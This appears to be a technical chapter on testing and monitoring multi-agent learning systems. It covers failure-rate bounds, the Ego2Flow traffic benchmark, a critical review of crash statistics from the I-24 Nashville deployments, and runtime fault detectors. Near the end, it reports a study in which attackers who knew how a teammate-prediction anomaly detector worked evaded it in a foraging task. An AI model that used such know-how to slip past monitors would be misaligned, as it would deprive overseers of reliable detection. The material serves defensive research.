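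### What a clean record leaves open

Even a perfect benchmark result says little about rare failures. Suppose a team completes n independent episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 simulated episodes without a failure, a failure rate as high as 0.03% is still plausible. At that rate, a warehouse fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day could average three collisions a day. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million takes three million episodes without a failure.

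One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 15,800 episodes to bring it back to 0.03%. If the developer retrains the team to fix the fault, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier episodes tested a different policy.

The formula assumes that the episodes are drawn at random from the operating conditions. If it rains in 1% of episodes, 10,000 episodes without a failure include only about 100 in rain, too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 3% in rain. Repeating the same scenario adds no evidence if the policy and simulator are both deterministic.

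Testers must also account for every episode they start. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular repositories of code for training and evaluating agents and found that none reported, alongside their main scores, how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped. If five of 10,000 episodes crashed and the tester left them out, the bound would appear to be 0.03%. The correct bound would be about 0.1% if the team of agents had caused all five crashes.

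### Why agents in one run are not separate tests

The 100 results from one run of a 100-agent simulation do not count as 100 separate tests, because the agents share weather and traffic, and often a network, so they tend to fail together. The correlation ρ measures this tendency. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that a second agent fails in a run where one already has.

With m agents per run, correlation multiplies the variance of the average result by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of agent-episodes by this factor gives the number of independent tests they are worth:

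$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The table applies this to 100 clean runs with 100 agents each, or 10,000 agent-episodes.

| Correlation ρ | Divisor | Equivalent independent tests | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 5,025 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 917 | 0.33% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the bound 11 times higher. The correction is a rule of thumb here, because it comes from the variance of an average and not from the chance of seeing no failures. With no failures from which to estimate ρ, testers can use near misses, such as how often several robots in the same run come within half a metre of another. Counting whole runs is more cautious and gives a bound of 3%. It is also the natural choice if one agent's failure stops the entire system.

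### Searching for rare failures

Random episodes are slow to reveal failures that need several unlucky events at once. Suppose two robots collide only when a message arrives late, a wheel slips and a box blocks the aisle, and each of these happens independently in 1% of episodes. All three coincide, on average, once in a million episodes. An adversarial search scores each episode by how close the robots came, then uses the scores to choose which conditions to try next. If a late message brings the robots slightly closer, the search keeps it and adds another change, so it might find the collision within a few hundred episodes.

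A search that picks test conditions for their danger is useful because it can find specific failures for developers to study and fix. Developers also need to check whether the conditions behind each failure could occur in the intended use. The share of tests that fail in such a search is not the system's failure rate, because the conditions were chosen to be dangerous. A search that finds no failures does not put a bound on that rate either.

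Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. If the conditions x have probability p(x) in operation and q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate over n episodes is

$$\hat{P}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a radio breaks in one episode in 1,000, and the team then has a 2% chance of a collision. Ten thousand ordinary episodes would include about ten broken radios and probably no collisions. If the tester breaks the radio in half of the episodes, there will be about 100 collisions. Each one counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a collision, so the estimated rate is 0.002%, which is correct.

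This estimate covers only the danger the tester knew about. The other 5,000 episodes, with a working radio, cannot rule out failure rates of up to 0.06%, twice the limit that 10,000 ordinary episodes would give. Importance sampling can therefore measure a known danger precisely while making the test worse at detecting unknown ones.

Splitting also yields a rate, by dividing a rare failure into more common stages. The tester saves the simulator's state whenever two robots come within 2 metres, then restarts from those states with new random events to see how often the robots come within 1 metre. The tester then restarts from the 1-metre states in the same way to see how often the robots collide. If the three stages have probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2%, the collision rate is their product, 0.01%. The tester can estimate it with a thousand episodes per stage, whereas 3,000 ordinary episodes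 would probably contain no collision. The method needs a good measure of how close the team is to failing. The distance between robots, for instance, would not help much in finding a failure in which every robot stops and waits for another.

### Scoring the whole system

A test that measures only the agents under test can also miss harm to others. A car that brakes sharply may finish its own trip safely while the drivers behind it lose time. *Ego2Flow* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores the traffic as a whole. The benchmark, released in November 2026, has simulated maps of six American cities with eight test areas in each. The tested driving policy controls every car in one setting and about 30% of cars in the other, where a standard controller drives the rest. The tested cars all run copies of one policy and were not trained as a team, but the same measurements would work for a trained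 team.

The benchmark uses eight measures, including delay, collisions, hard braking and energy use. Delay covers every requested trip, even those still waiting to enter the road network, so it would reveal whether a group of traffic signals had shortened its queues by holding cars outside the district. Another measure tracks how a disturbance passes along a line of cars. The lead car slows sharply, and the benchmark divides the largest drop in speed among the followers by the leader's drop. If the leader slows by 5 metres per second and the follower that slows most does so by 8, the ratio is 1.6, which means the disturbance has grown.

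| Driving policy | Type | Total score out of 100 | Disturbance score out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM-based controller | Fixed rules | 71.8 | 0.52 |
| Traffic Manager | Fixed rules | 64.6 | 0.49 |
| LEAD | Learned | 54.2 | 0.15 |
| UniAD | Learned | 49.2 | 0.24 |
| Alpamayo | Learned | 37.5 | 0.19 |

A disturbance score of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 1, and lower scores mean the disturbance grew. LEAD performs strongly on benchmarks that judge each car by its own trip, yet it scored worst on this measure. The comparison does not show that learned policies are worse in general, because the two rule-based controllers received exact information from the simulator while the learned policies had to interpret sensor data.

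The results table gives no confidence intervals. The reported shares of invalid runs, 1.04% for LEAD and 2.08% for Alpamayo, match one and two runs out of 96, which suggests a single run per area and setting. That is too few to be sure which of LEAD and UniAD ranks higher. The total score gives collisions the same weight as energy use, so a policy could offset more crashes by using less electricity. The collision scores also do not represent accident rates on real roads. A run with x collisions per kilometre scores 1/(1 + x), so even the best average, 0.92, implies at least one collision about every 11 kilometres.

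Simulation has a clear advantage for this kind of measurement because testers can run the same traffic twice, with and without the new policy. This avoids the interference between vehicles that complicates comparisons on real roads.

### Errors that more runs cannot remove

All these rates and bounds describe the simulator. Running more episodes reduces random error, but not the error caused by differences between the simulator and the real world. If a team fails in 0.001% of simulated episodes and 1% of real ones, ten million simulated episodes will only produce a more precise estimate of the 0.001%. More runs in the training simulator would never have revealed that the block-building robots relied on moving in step.

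Developers can measure parts of the difference between simulation and reality. Dong and colleagues gave a frozen driving model real camera images and matching images from their simulated cities, then compared the paths it planned for the next five seconds. The paths were 0.8 metres apart on average and 2.1 metres apart after five seconds. This check covers the images a policy receives, but not how other road users respond to the policy's driving. In *Ego2Flow* the surrounding cars follow a standard controller, and the benchmark does not test whether human drivers would brake or change lanes in the same way.

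## What two field deployments on a Nashville highway show

Unlike in a simulation, each morning's traffic on a real highway happens only once, so nobody can observe how many crashes or how much delay there would have been under different control. A field evaluation has to estimate this unobserved outcome, called the counterfactual, from other days, roads or vehicles, and its conclusions are only as reliable as that estimate.

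Two deployments on Interstate 24, southeast of Nashville, show how difficult it is to use cooperative multi-agent learning in real systems. In November 2022, researchers put 100 partly automated cars into ordinary traffic to smooth stop-and-go waves. Since 8 March 2024, a learned policy has set the speed limits on 17 miles of the same highway, which carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day.

### Estimating the counterfactual

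A before-and-after study uses the same road in an earlier period to estimate what would have happened without the system. The measured change therefore includes the effects of everything else that changed, such as traffic growth, the weather or a wider exit ramp. In *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, Gu and Han (2025) also warn of regression to the mean. If a road averages 100 crashes a year and the authorities install new equipment after a year with 115, the next year will probably have about 100 even if the equipment has no effect. That drop would look like a 13% improvement.

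Comparison roads can remove changes that affect a whole region. If B and A are the numbers of crashes before and after, on the treated road T and the comparison roads C, the estimated effect is

$$\frac{A_T/B_T}{A_C/B_C}.$$

A value of 0.9 means 10% fewer crashes than expected. The method assumes that, without the system, crashes would have changed by the same proportion on all the roads, which is hard to check with only one or two comparison roads.

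Interference is the effect of treated units on untreated ones, and it can bias a comparison even if researchers choose the treated units at random. Suppose a controlled car smooths traffic so that it and every vehicle behind it use 10% less fuel. Comparing the car with the vehicles behind it would show no difference, even though they all saved fuel. Interference can also exaggerate a benefit. If lower speed limits lead some drivers to switch to a comparison road and they crash there, each crash counts twice in the system's favour, once as a crash avoided on the highway and once as a crash on the comparison road.

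One remedy is to turn the system on for the whole highway on randomly chosen days and compare those days with the rest. Vehicles on the road together then share the same treatment. Some effects carry over from one period to the next. A queue that forms while the system is off may still be there when it comes back on, so it is best to switch overnight. Drivers' habits last longer, and those who have learned to trust the signs may slow down at a familiar spot even when the signs are off. The sample size is closer to the number of days than the number of vehicles. The speed-limit system affected 28 million trips in its first six months, but those trips took place on only 184 days.

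Researchers can also randomise whole areas, drawing lots to decide which highways get the system. If the highways are far enough apart, this deals with both interference and habits, but it takes many highways. If two out of four highways get the system, there are only six possible draws. Even if the system does nothing, the draw has a one in six chance of picking the two highways that were going to improve most anyway.

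### One policy copied to 100 cars

In dense traffic, a slight slowdown can grow from car to car until vehicles stop. A car that keeps a steady speed can absorb part of this wave, saving fuel for itself and the vehicles behind it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 21 people drove around a closed ring until waves formed, and one car then switched to a hand-written controller. Variation in speed fell by 50% to 80% and fuel consumption by 20% to 40%. Because the ring had the same drivers throughout and no other traffic, the minutes before the switch gave a fair estimate of what would have happened without the controller, but a highway doesn't allow such a clean comparison.

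For the highway test, Jang and colleagues trained a single agent with proximal policy optimisation in a one-lane simulator. The lead vehicle replayed speeds recorded on I-24. The controlled car followed it, and 24 vehicles simulated with a standard model of human driving followed the controlled car. The policy controlled only speed, so a person still had to steer. They evaluated the policy in simulation with eight such groups in a row and then copied it to the fleet.

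The cars did not communicate with each other. A central server sent them information about the traffic ahead, including target speeds from a planning program. The program relied on commercial data that were about three minutes old and averaged across all lanes and over stretches of 500 to 800 metres.

The fleet was therefore a set of identical agents that had not trained together. The policy was trained with no other controlled cars on the road, and in the evaluation the controlled cars were 25 vehicles apart. On the highway, two of them could end up side by side or one directly behind the other. The test is good evidence that engineers can put a learned policy into many real vehicles, but weak evidence about cooperative training. Jang and colleagues also describe a simulation of a California freeway in which the controlled cars did train together. When these cars made up 10% of the traffic,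 average fuel consumption fell by 25%. In a simulated bottleneck, the single-agent controller used in the field test saved about 3%. The two simulations differ in too many ways for the gap to show what joint training adds.

The shared server created risks that testing the policy alone would not reveal. If the server fails or responds slowly, all the cars stop getting up-to-date target speeds at once. If a car's software records the wrong direction of travel, it may receive speeds meant for traffic going the other way. The engineers found bugs in the equipment around the policy during the test. Data from a day with a fault like these cannot fairly represent traffic either with or without the system.

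The field test lasted only a week, so the weather on a single day could change the result. If it rains on the baseline day, analysts who compare it with the other days will mistake the effect of wet roads for an effect of the controlled cars. They can avoid this by comparing vehicles on the same day at different distances behind a controlled car, using distance as a proxy for how strongly the car influences them. But a vehicle far behind one controlled car may be close behind another, or may still benefit from the first, and the comparison would then understate the effect. Vehicles also bunch together in slow traffic, so those close behind a controlled car tend to be in different conditions from those further back. Switching each car's controller on and off at random times would help with this difference in conditions, but the more distant vehicles could still be influenced by controlled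 cars.

### From eight simulated signs to 67 real ones

In the speed-limit system that Zhang and colleagues built, each of the 67 agents controls one gantry over the highway. The gantries are about half a mile apart, with 34 westbound, towards Nashville, and 33 eastbound. Every 30 seconds each agent chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour, based on the speed and density of traffic at its own radar sensor and the next one upstream, and on the limit chosen at the next gantry downstream. The agents choose in order, starting furthest downstream, so that each can take account of the limit ahead. Their rewards favour low limits in congestion, gradual steps down towards the end of a queue, and high limits when the road is clear.

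Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents with MAPPO on a simulated seven-mile stretch. Traffic from a ramp created a queue in the first hour, and lighter traffic let it clear in the second. They assumed only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, since they expected low compliance on the real road. All the agents share one network, so the researchers could copy it to 34 agents on a simulated version of the full 17 miles. The network handled several bottlenecks and different levels of compliance there without further training.

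The next step was open-loop testing, in which the software receives live traffic data and calculates speed limits but does not display them. The learned policy ran this way from 1 January to 8 March 2024, while an older, rule-based program controlled the signs. Open-loop testing can reveal software crashes, missing data and strange speed limits, but not how drivers would respond, because they never see the policy's limits.

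A mask removes any choice more than 10 miles per hour above the limit at the next gantry downstream, so that drivers never face a steeper drop between signs. Three guards then adjust what remains:

- Speed matching corrects limits far from the actual speed of the traffic. If the policy picks 30 while traffic is moving at 43, the sign shows 50, or less if the 10-mile rule requires it.
- A cap keeps each limit at or below the legal maximum for that stretch.
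- The last guard removes isolated peaks. If three successive signs would show 30, 60 and 50, the middle one drops to 50.

The state's traffic software checks the results against the rules again before it displays them.

The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) describes the wider decision system as learning from real-world data. Zhang and colleagues describe taking a policy from the simulator and adding the mask and guards, which suggests that the network itself stayed fixed. The software around it kept changing, with 16 releases by December 2024, each tested separately.

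### How often the guards stepped in

Zhang and colleagues examined about 34 million decisions made over six months and counted how often each guard changed the policy's choice. The table leaves out the six gantries in each direction with special maximum limits.

| Traffic | Policy's choice displayed unchanged | Changed by speed matching | Changed to remove a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all hours | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
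| Westbound, peak hours | 93.0% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Eastbound, all hours | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.8% |

The often-quoted figure of 98% covers all hours, including nights when traffic flows freely and the correct limit is the maximum. In eastbound peak hours, when the choice of limit matters most, the guards changed about one decision in seven. With the special gantries included, the policy's choice went unchanged 81.3% of the time westbound and 87.4% eastbound. The network had trained as if every stretch allowed 70 miles per hour, so the cap had to correct it at those gantries whenever traffic was clear.

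These percentages also leave out the mask's interventions, which happen before the count begins. If the network would have chosen 70 but the mask allowed only 50 or less, the result still counts as the policy's own choice. A developer who wants to know how far to trust the learned policy should count the mask's interventions too. A choice that was left unchanged broke none of the rules, but it may still have been a poor speed limit.

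### Warnings as a stand-in for crashes

Crashes are too rare to judge a speed-limit system quickly, so evaluators also use surrogate measures, which stand in for a rare harm and are frequent and easy to measure. A surrogate is useful if a system that improves it also reduces the harm. Zhang and colleagues measured whether the signs warned drivers about slow traffic. They counted a warning as missed if a vehicle dropped below 30 miles per hour between two gantries and the first gantry's sign had not shown 30 as the vehicle passed. They counted a warning as false if the sign showed 30 but the vehicle never slowed to 40.

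They tested this on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, along about four miles of road where 276 research cameras record the traffic. They used the camera data to reconstruct the speeds that vehicles would have encountered at each time and place.

| Control program and its input | Data used for grading | Successful warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
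| Learned policy, radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Older rules, radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy, cameras | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The learned policy missed 11.4% of the situations that called for a warning, and the older rules missed 25.6%. The published "14% improvement" is the difference in percentage points, which understates the result, because missed warnings fell by more than half. This is the best-controlled comparison in either deployment, since both programs worked from the same traffic on the same mornings. Its weakness is that only the learned policy's limits reached drivers, so the older rules were responding to traffic that the learned policy had shaped.

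The first two rows show why testers should grade a policy with a sensor it does not use. Radar readings are averaged over all lanes and over 90 seconds, which hides brief slowdowns from both the policy and anyone grading it with the same data. Testers using only the radar data would have concluded that the signs missed 2% of slowdowns, but the rate measured with cameras was 11%.

The learned policy also responded faster to unexpected congestion, such as the queue behind a crash. Zhang and colleagues identified 546 of these events in traffic plots from January to June 2024. The learned policy's average response time was under a minute, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older rules, a 75% reduction. At 60 miles per hour, a driver covers about 1.6 miles in the time saved. The start times came from radar data, so they exclude any delay between a crash and the first slowdown visible on radar.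 The traffic control centre took more than nine minutes to log the events it recorded, but this comparison is less useful because a log entry alone doesn't warn drivers.

Warnings prevent crashes only if drivers act on them. Gu and Han compared traffic speeds with the posted limits between September 2023 and April 2024, mostly before the learned policy took over. In peak hours, drivers followed the limits least reliably in the fast lane, and less reliably when heading into Nashville in the morning than when leaving in the afternoon. The warning test took place in morning traffic heading into Nashville, so better warnings may have prevented fewer crashes than the same improvement would have in afternoon traffic leaving the city.

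### Where the 26% came from

Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract and introduction that the system has reduced the crash rate by 26%. They call the crash data preliminary. In the results section, they compare the year before the signs went live, on 20 June 2023, with the year after, and separate crashes by whether the nearest sign was active, meaning it showed a limit below the maximum. For the earlier year, they ran old radar data through the control program to work out when the signs would have been active.

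| | Crashes a month, before | Crashes a month, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The total row is a simple addition, and it shows that the number of crashes hardly changed. No calculation in the paper produces 26%. The figure equals the 14% fall plus the 12% rise, and that is probably its origin, but percentages with different starting points cannot be added in this way. To compare active with inactive periods, one ratio has to be divided by the other:

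$$\frac{15.8/18.4}{26.5/23.6}=0.765.$$

This is a fall of 23.5% relative to the inactive periods. Either way, the number of crashes did not fall, although a reader who sees that the system reduced the highway's crash rate by 26% will assume that it did. The department's report gives the 14% and 12% figures but does not repeat the 26%.

Chance alone could account for the 14% fall. If crashes occur independently at a steady average rate, the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution. There were about 221 crashes with the signs active in the first year and 190 in the second, so the 95% interval for the logarithm of the ratio is

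$$\ln\frac{15.8}{18.4}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{221}+\frac{1}{190}}.$$

This corresponds to a change between −29% and +4%. The same method gives a change of about −40% to −2% relative to inactive periods, an interval that only just excludes no effect. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because crashes cluster on days with bad weather and one crash can cause another.

The division into active and inactive periods is also uncertain. Gu and Han found that the old radar detectors often reported speeds that were much too high or too low, particularly near the two ends of the corridor. The highway authority began to replace them only in March 2023, so most of the "before" year depends on the old ones. Suppose false low readings made the signs appear active for 2.6 crashes a month (6% of crashes) that happened in free-flowing traffic. Moving those crashes to the inactive row would remove the entire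 fall in active periods and nearly all of the rise in inactive ones. An error of a few minutes in the recorded time of a crash could also put it in the wrong row, because the signs become active in response to the queue that the crash causes.

The figures would be of little use for judging the learned policy even if they were exact, because the policy controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of the "after" year. Zhang and colleagues combined its results with those from the older program to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects. A fall in crashes over that year would therefore mostly be evidence about the effect of having variable speed limits at all.

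Incomplete records add a bias that is hard to measure. Of the crashes that research cameras detected over about five months, the control centre had logged 56% and the police database included 45%, while 36% appeared in neither. If the control centre's share had risen from 56% to 60%, its count would have grown by 7% with no additional crashes. Something similar may have happened, since the department estimates that this share rose by 7% after the signs went live. The true fall could therefore be larger than 14%.

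### Comparison roads and shared equipment

The best evidence that the project prevented crashes comes from other highways. The Tennessee Department of Transportation used police-reported crashes on I-65 south of Nashville and I-40 east of the city. The annual rates below cover two periods, January 2021 to June 2023 and July 2023 to June 2024.

| Highway | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
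| I-24 | 1,806 | 1,776 | −2% |
| I-65 south | 742 | 888 | +20% |
| I-40 east | 977 | 1,060 | +9% |
| Two comparison roads together | 1,719 | 1,948 | +13% |

Dividing the ratio for I-24 by the ratio for the comparison roads gives 0.87, or 13% fewer crashes than expected. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval runs from about −20% to −6%, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. The choice of comparison road is a larger source of uncertainty. The estimated reduction is 18% using only I-65 and 9% using only I-40, and nobody can tell which road better represents what would have happened on I-24. Traffic growth does not explain the result, because traffic grew by 6.6% on I-24, about 5% on I-65 and a little over 3% on I-40, which should have increased crashes most on I-24.

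This 13% reflects the whole project. Overhead signs that close individual lanes went live on the same day and on the same gantries as the variable limits, so no before-and-after comparison can separate their effects. The project also included new radar detectors, cameras and emergency pull-offs, longer ramps, and better traffic signals on a parallel road, some of them in place before June 2023. The department could have learned more by temporarily switching off parts of the system, but it ruled this out to avoid depriving the public of possible benefits.

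Instead, it compared each stage of the project with the same months in earlier years.

| Stage | All primary crashes | Rear-end crashes | Cost of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New signs only, June to September 2023 | 448 → 369 (−18%) | −17% | −30% |
| Rule-based decision system, September 2023 to February 2024 | 827 → 822 (−1%) | 0% | −18% |
| Learned policy, March to December 2024 | 1,528 → 1,283 (−16%) | −23% | +14% |

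The drop in rear-end crashes under the learned policy is encouraging, because warnings about slow traffic should prevent this kind of crash. But total crashes fell slightly more in the first stage, before the decision system was running. The stages also cover different seasons, and this table has no comparison roads. The table therefore does not establish that the learned policy works better than the rules it replaced.

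The severity figures are less clear. In the last stage, serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30 and fatal crashes fell from 9 to 8, changes well within what chance would produce. The department attributes the $32 million rise in cost mainly to the serious injuries. But at its own values, three more of those crashes add $3.8 million and one fewer fatal crash saves $13.2 million, so these changes cannot explain the rise. Either crashes with less severe injuries became much more common or there is a mistake in the figures.

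### A separate evaluation

Gu and Han, at the University of Tennessee, used a stronger method. They fitted a statistical model to crashes on I-24 and on three comparison stretches in Nashville, then used it to predict how many crashes I-24 would have had without the new signs. The model accounts for regional trends and regression to the mean. Their evaluation is separate but not fully independent, because the same state department paid for it and they describe themselves as part of the project team.

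I-24 had 1,130 rear-end crashes, 14% fewer than the 1,314 the model predicted, which fits the expected effect of the signs. It had 2,323 non-fatal crashes of all types, about 6% fewer than the predicted 2,476. Gu and Han do not report how uncertain the predictions are.

Some of their other results contradict one another. They report an 18.1% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but the same table lists 34 such crashes against a prediction of 29, which would be an increase. Total crashes fell from 2,750 to 2,330 after the signs began operating, according to one table, but rose from 2,970 to 3,046 in another that also covers two years before and after. The tables may draw on different databases or lengths of road. Gu and Han warn that the state's crash databases are inconsistent with each other and that nobody has fully reconciled them.

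Reports also differ on secondary crashes, which happen in the queue or confusion after an earlier crash. Zhang and colleagues report that these fell by half, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. For almost the same two years, Gu and Han count 97 and then 78, a fall of 20%. Comparing two years before with two years after, they count 213 and 174, a fall of 18%, although their text gives 13.8%. Some of the change may also come from their definition, which counts a crash as secondary if it happens within two miles of an earlier one and before crews have cleared it. The department reports that clearance times fell by 20%, which shortens the period in which a crash can qualify.

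The two state-funded evaluations also give different estimates of the project's return. The department estimates benefits of $4.98 for every dollar spent, and Gu and Han estimate $1.13. Much of the gap comes from how they treat deaths. The department counts one prevented fatal crash a year, worth $13.2 million, which is 44% of its annual crash savings. It bases this on a drop from 22 fatal crashes in two and a half years (8.8 a year) to 8 in one year. Without that prevented crash, the department's benefit-cost ratio falls to about 2.8. Gu and Han leave out deaths because there were too few to support a conclusion, and they use a shorter equipment lifetime and a higher discount rate. They also find that delays increased, while the department counts a small saving. Both ratios cover the entire project, so they cannot show whether the learned policy repaid its own cost.

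Gu and Han say they did not evaluate the decision system. They date its deployment to late summer 2025, more than a year later than Zhang and colleagues and the department do. Their results therefore apply to the variable limits and lane signs, whichever program set the limits.

The federal summary omits most of these qualifications. The headline of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) states that the system "led to" a 14% reduction in crashes on the corridor. The summary leaves out the 12% rise when the signs were inactive and the results from the comparison roads. A highway agency in another state that read only this page would not know that the total in that comparison stayed the same, or that the older rules controlled the signs for most of the year.

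### A fairer test of the learned policy

Tennessee could compare the learned policy with the older rules without turning the signs off. Both programs already run on the corridor's data. Each night, the control centre could randomly choose which program controls the signs the next day, while giving each the same number of Mondays, Tuesdays and so on. Drivers would have working speed limits throughout, so the objection to switching the system off would not apply. Traffic growth, new ramps and changes in crash reporting would affect both programs equally.

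A trial that counts only crashes would need about 2,800 of them in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference, assuming Poisson counts. At the rate in the police records, that would take about 19 months, and detecting a 5% difference would take nearly seven years. Missed warnings and sudden braking are much more common, so the research cameras could reveal a difference in either within weeks. If the trial continued long enough to count crashes, it would also show whether the program with better warnings had fewer of them.

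## Detecting failures in operation

A failure that never occurred in testing may still occur in use. Operators then have to notice that something is wrong, judge whether it is serious, find the agent or interaction responsible, and bring the system to a safe state. Suppose a warehouse robot starts braking late. The fleet may have to slow down within seconds, while engineers could need days to trace the fault to a worn wheel, a late message or another robot. Operators therefore need a way to make the system safe before anyone knows the cause.

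Failures can be difficult to notice. A conventional program often stops with an error message, but a language-model agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

### What to monitor

| Level | What to record | A failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Inputs, and whether its actions suit them | A stuck sensor or motor |
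| Between agents | Messages, delays, and whether actions fit together | Two robots reading the same message differently |
| Team | Deliveries, queues, recovery after a disturbance | A fleet that is gradually slowing down |
| Outsiders | Delays, near misses and complaints | Queues pushed onto roads without sensors |
| Safety guard | How often it steps in, for which agent and why | A policy that chooses unsafe actions more often |

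Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues warn in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* that the team reward alone may obscure what individual agents are doing, as it does with lazy agents. Data on outsiders should come from more than one source, since more than a third of the crashes that cameras detected in Nashville were missing from both official records. Guard interventions should be counted separately for busy periods, because including quiet hours can hide a high override rate.

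Some failures are visible only in how agents act together. Suppose two solar inverters on one street each measure the voltage every second and correct the whole error. If the voltage is 2 volts too high, each lowers it by 2 volts, which leaves it 2 volts too low. Each then raises it by 2 volts, and the swings continue. If each inverter corrects a multiple k of the error e, the error changes as

$$e_{t+1}=(1-2k)\,e_t.$$

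For a single inverter, the factor would be 1 − k. With k = 1.1, each correction by one inverter alone reduces the error to a tenth of its size, but two inverters together make the error 20% larger every second.

A monitor that compares each inverter's action with its reading would detect no fault in either inverter. With k = 1, the average voltage is also exactly on target. Comparing the two inverters' actions with each other reveals the fault, because both inverters always push in the same direction at the same moment.

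### Recognising unfamiliar situations

Out-of-distribution detection looks for situations unlike those in the agent's normal data. A common version learns how the environment usually responds to the agent's actions:

1. Developers record the agent in normal operation.
2. They train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. In use, the detector scores each step by how improbable the actual next state was.
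4. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold set from other normal recordings.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated moon landing with a single agent. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a detector scores a faulty step as more suspicious than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The false-alarm column shows how many normal steps would trigger an alarm if the threshold were set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delays are based on thresholds set beforehand on normal data, and a delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised an alarm.

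| Fault | Best ranking score | False alarms at that threshold | Average delay of that detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 steps |
| Stuck actuator | 0.919 | 51% | 45 steps |
| Gradual drift | 0.869 | 49% | 326 steps |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 85% | 323 steps |

The detector with the best average ranking score was the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score seen in normal operation. For gradual drift, another detector ranked steps less accurately but raised an alarm after 81 steps. Developers who choose a detector by its ranking score alone could end up with one that reports faults too late.

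Alarm scores can also rise during an episode when nothing is wrong. When Mittag and colleagues compared one detector's readings before and after the fault began, it appeared to score 0.90, but it scored only 0.54 when they compared each faulty step with the same moment in a normal run. A traffic signal operator could make the same mistake by comparing an alarm score at rush hour with one from the middle of the night.

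*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares 15 detectors in six simulated environments and reports the best results so far. It describes a detector that adjusts each score for the usual level at that time step and averages the last 20. Its ranking score was 0.958, and at the threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps, 12.8% of normal steps would trigger an alarm. The detector compares a forward prediction with a backward one, but Mittag and colleagues recommend a simpler version that uses only the forward prediction, because it did about as well and responded slightly sooner.

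A false-alarm rate of 12.8% per step is still far too high for continuous use. An agent that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so about 370 of them would trigger a false alarm. In practice, an operator would raise the threshold and accept missing more faulty steps.

### Predicting what teammates will do

Agents in a team can also watch one another. Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start with a team whose policies are frozen. Each agent gets an extra network, which learns to predict a teammate's next action from what the agent itself observes. In use, the agent scores each action a that the teammate takes by

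$$z=\log\frac{p(a)}{\max_{a'}p(a')},$$

where p is the predicted probability. If the network gives "wait" a probability of 60% and "turn left" 3%, waiting scores 0 and turning left scores −3.0. If it is less certain and gives the two actions 30% and 20%, turning left scores only −0.4. The agent averages recent scores and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. This also identifies the teammate that is misbehaving, whether an intruder has changed its observations or taken over its actions.

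In a ten-agent StarCraft battle lasting up to 150 steps, the method detected standard attacks on one agent in fewer than 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. When the attack began partway through the battle, detection took up to about 20 steps.

Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers that knew how the detector worked. In most tasks, these attackers had to do less damage to stay hidden. But in a foraging task, one attacker did as much damage as an unrestricted one and was caught only about 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that agents that see very different parts of their environment may be unable to predict one another, and that a small deviation can ruin a task that needs precise teamwork.

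The prediction networks are specific to one version of the team, so developers need to retrain them after any policy update. Otherwise, the detector may treat the new version's normal behaviour as suspicious.

### Cumulative sums for slow drift

A slow change may never produce a single alarming reading. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until together they become convincing. For a reading xₜ with a normal average μ, it calculates

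$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+x_t-\mu-k),$$

and raises an alarm when g exceeds a limit h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up, and the zero stops a run of good readings from hiding later bad ones.

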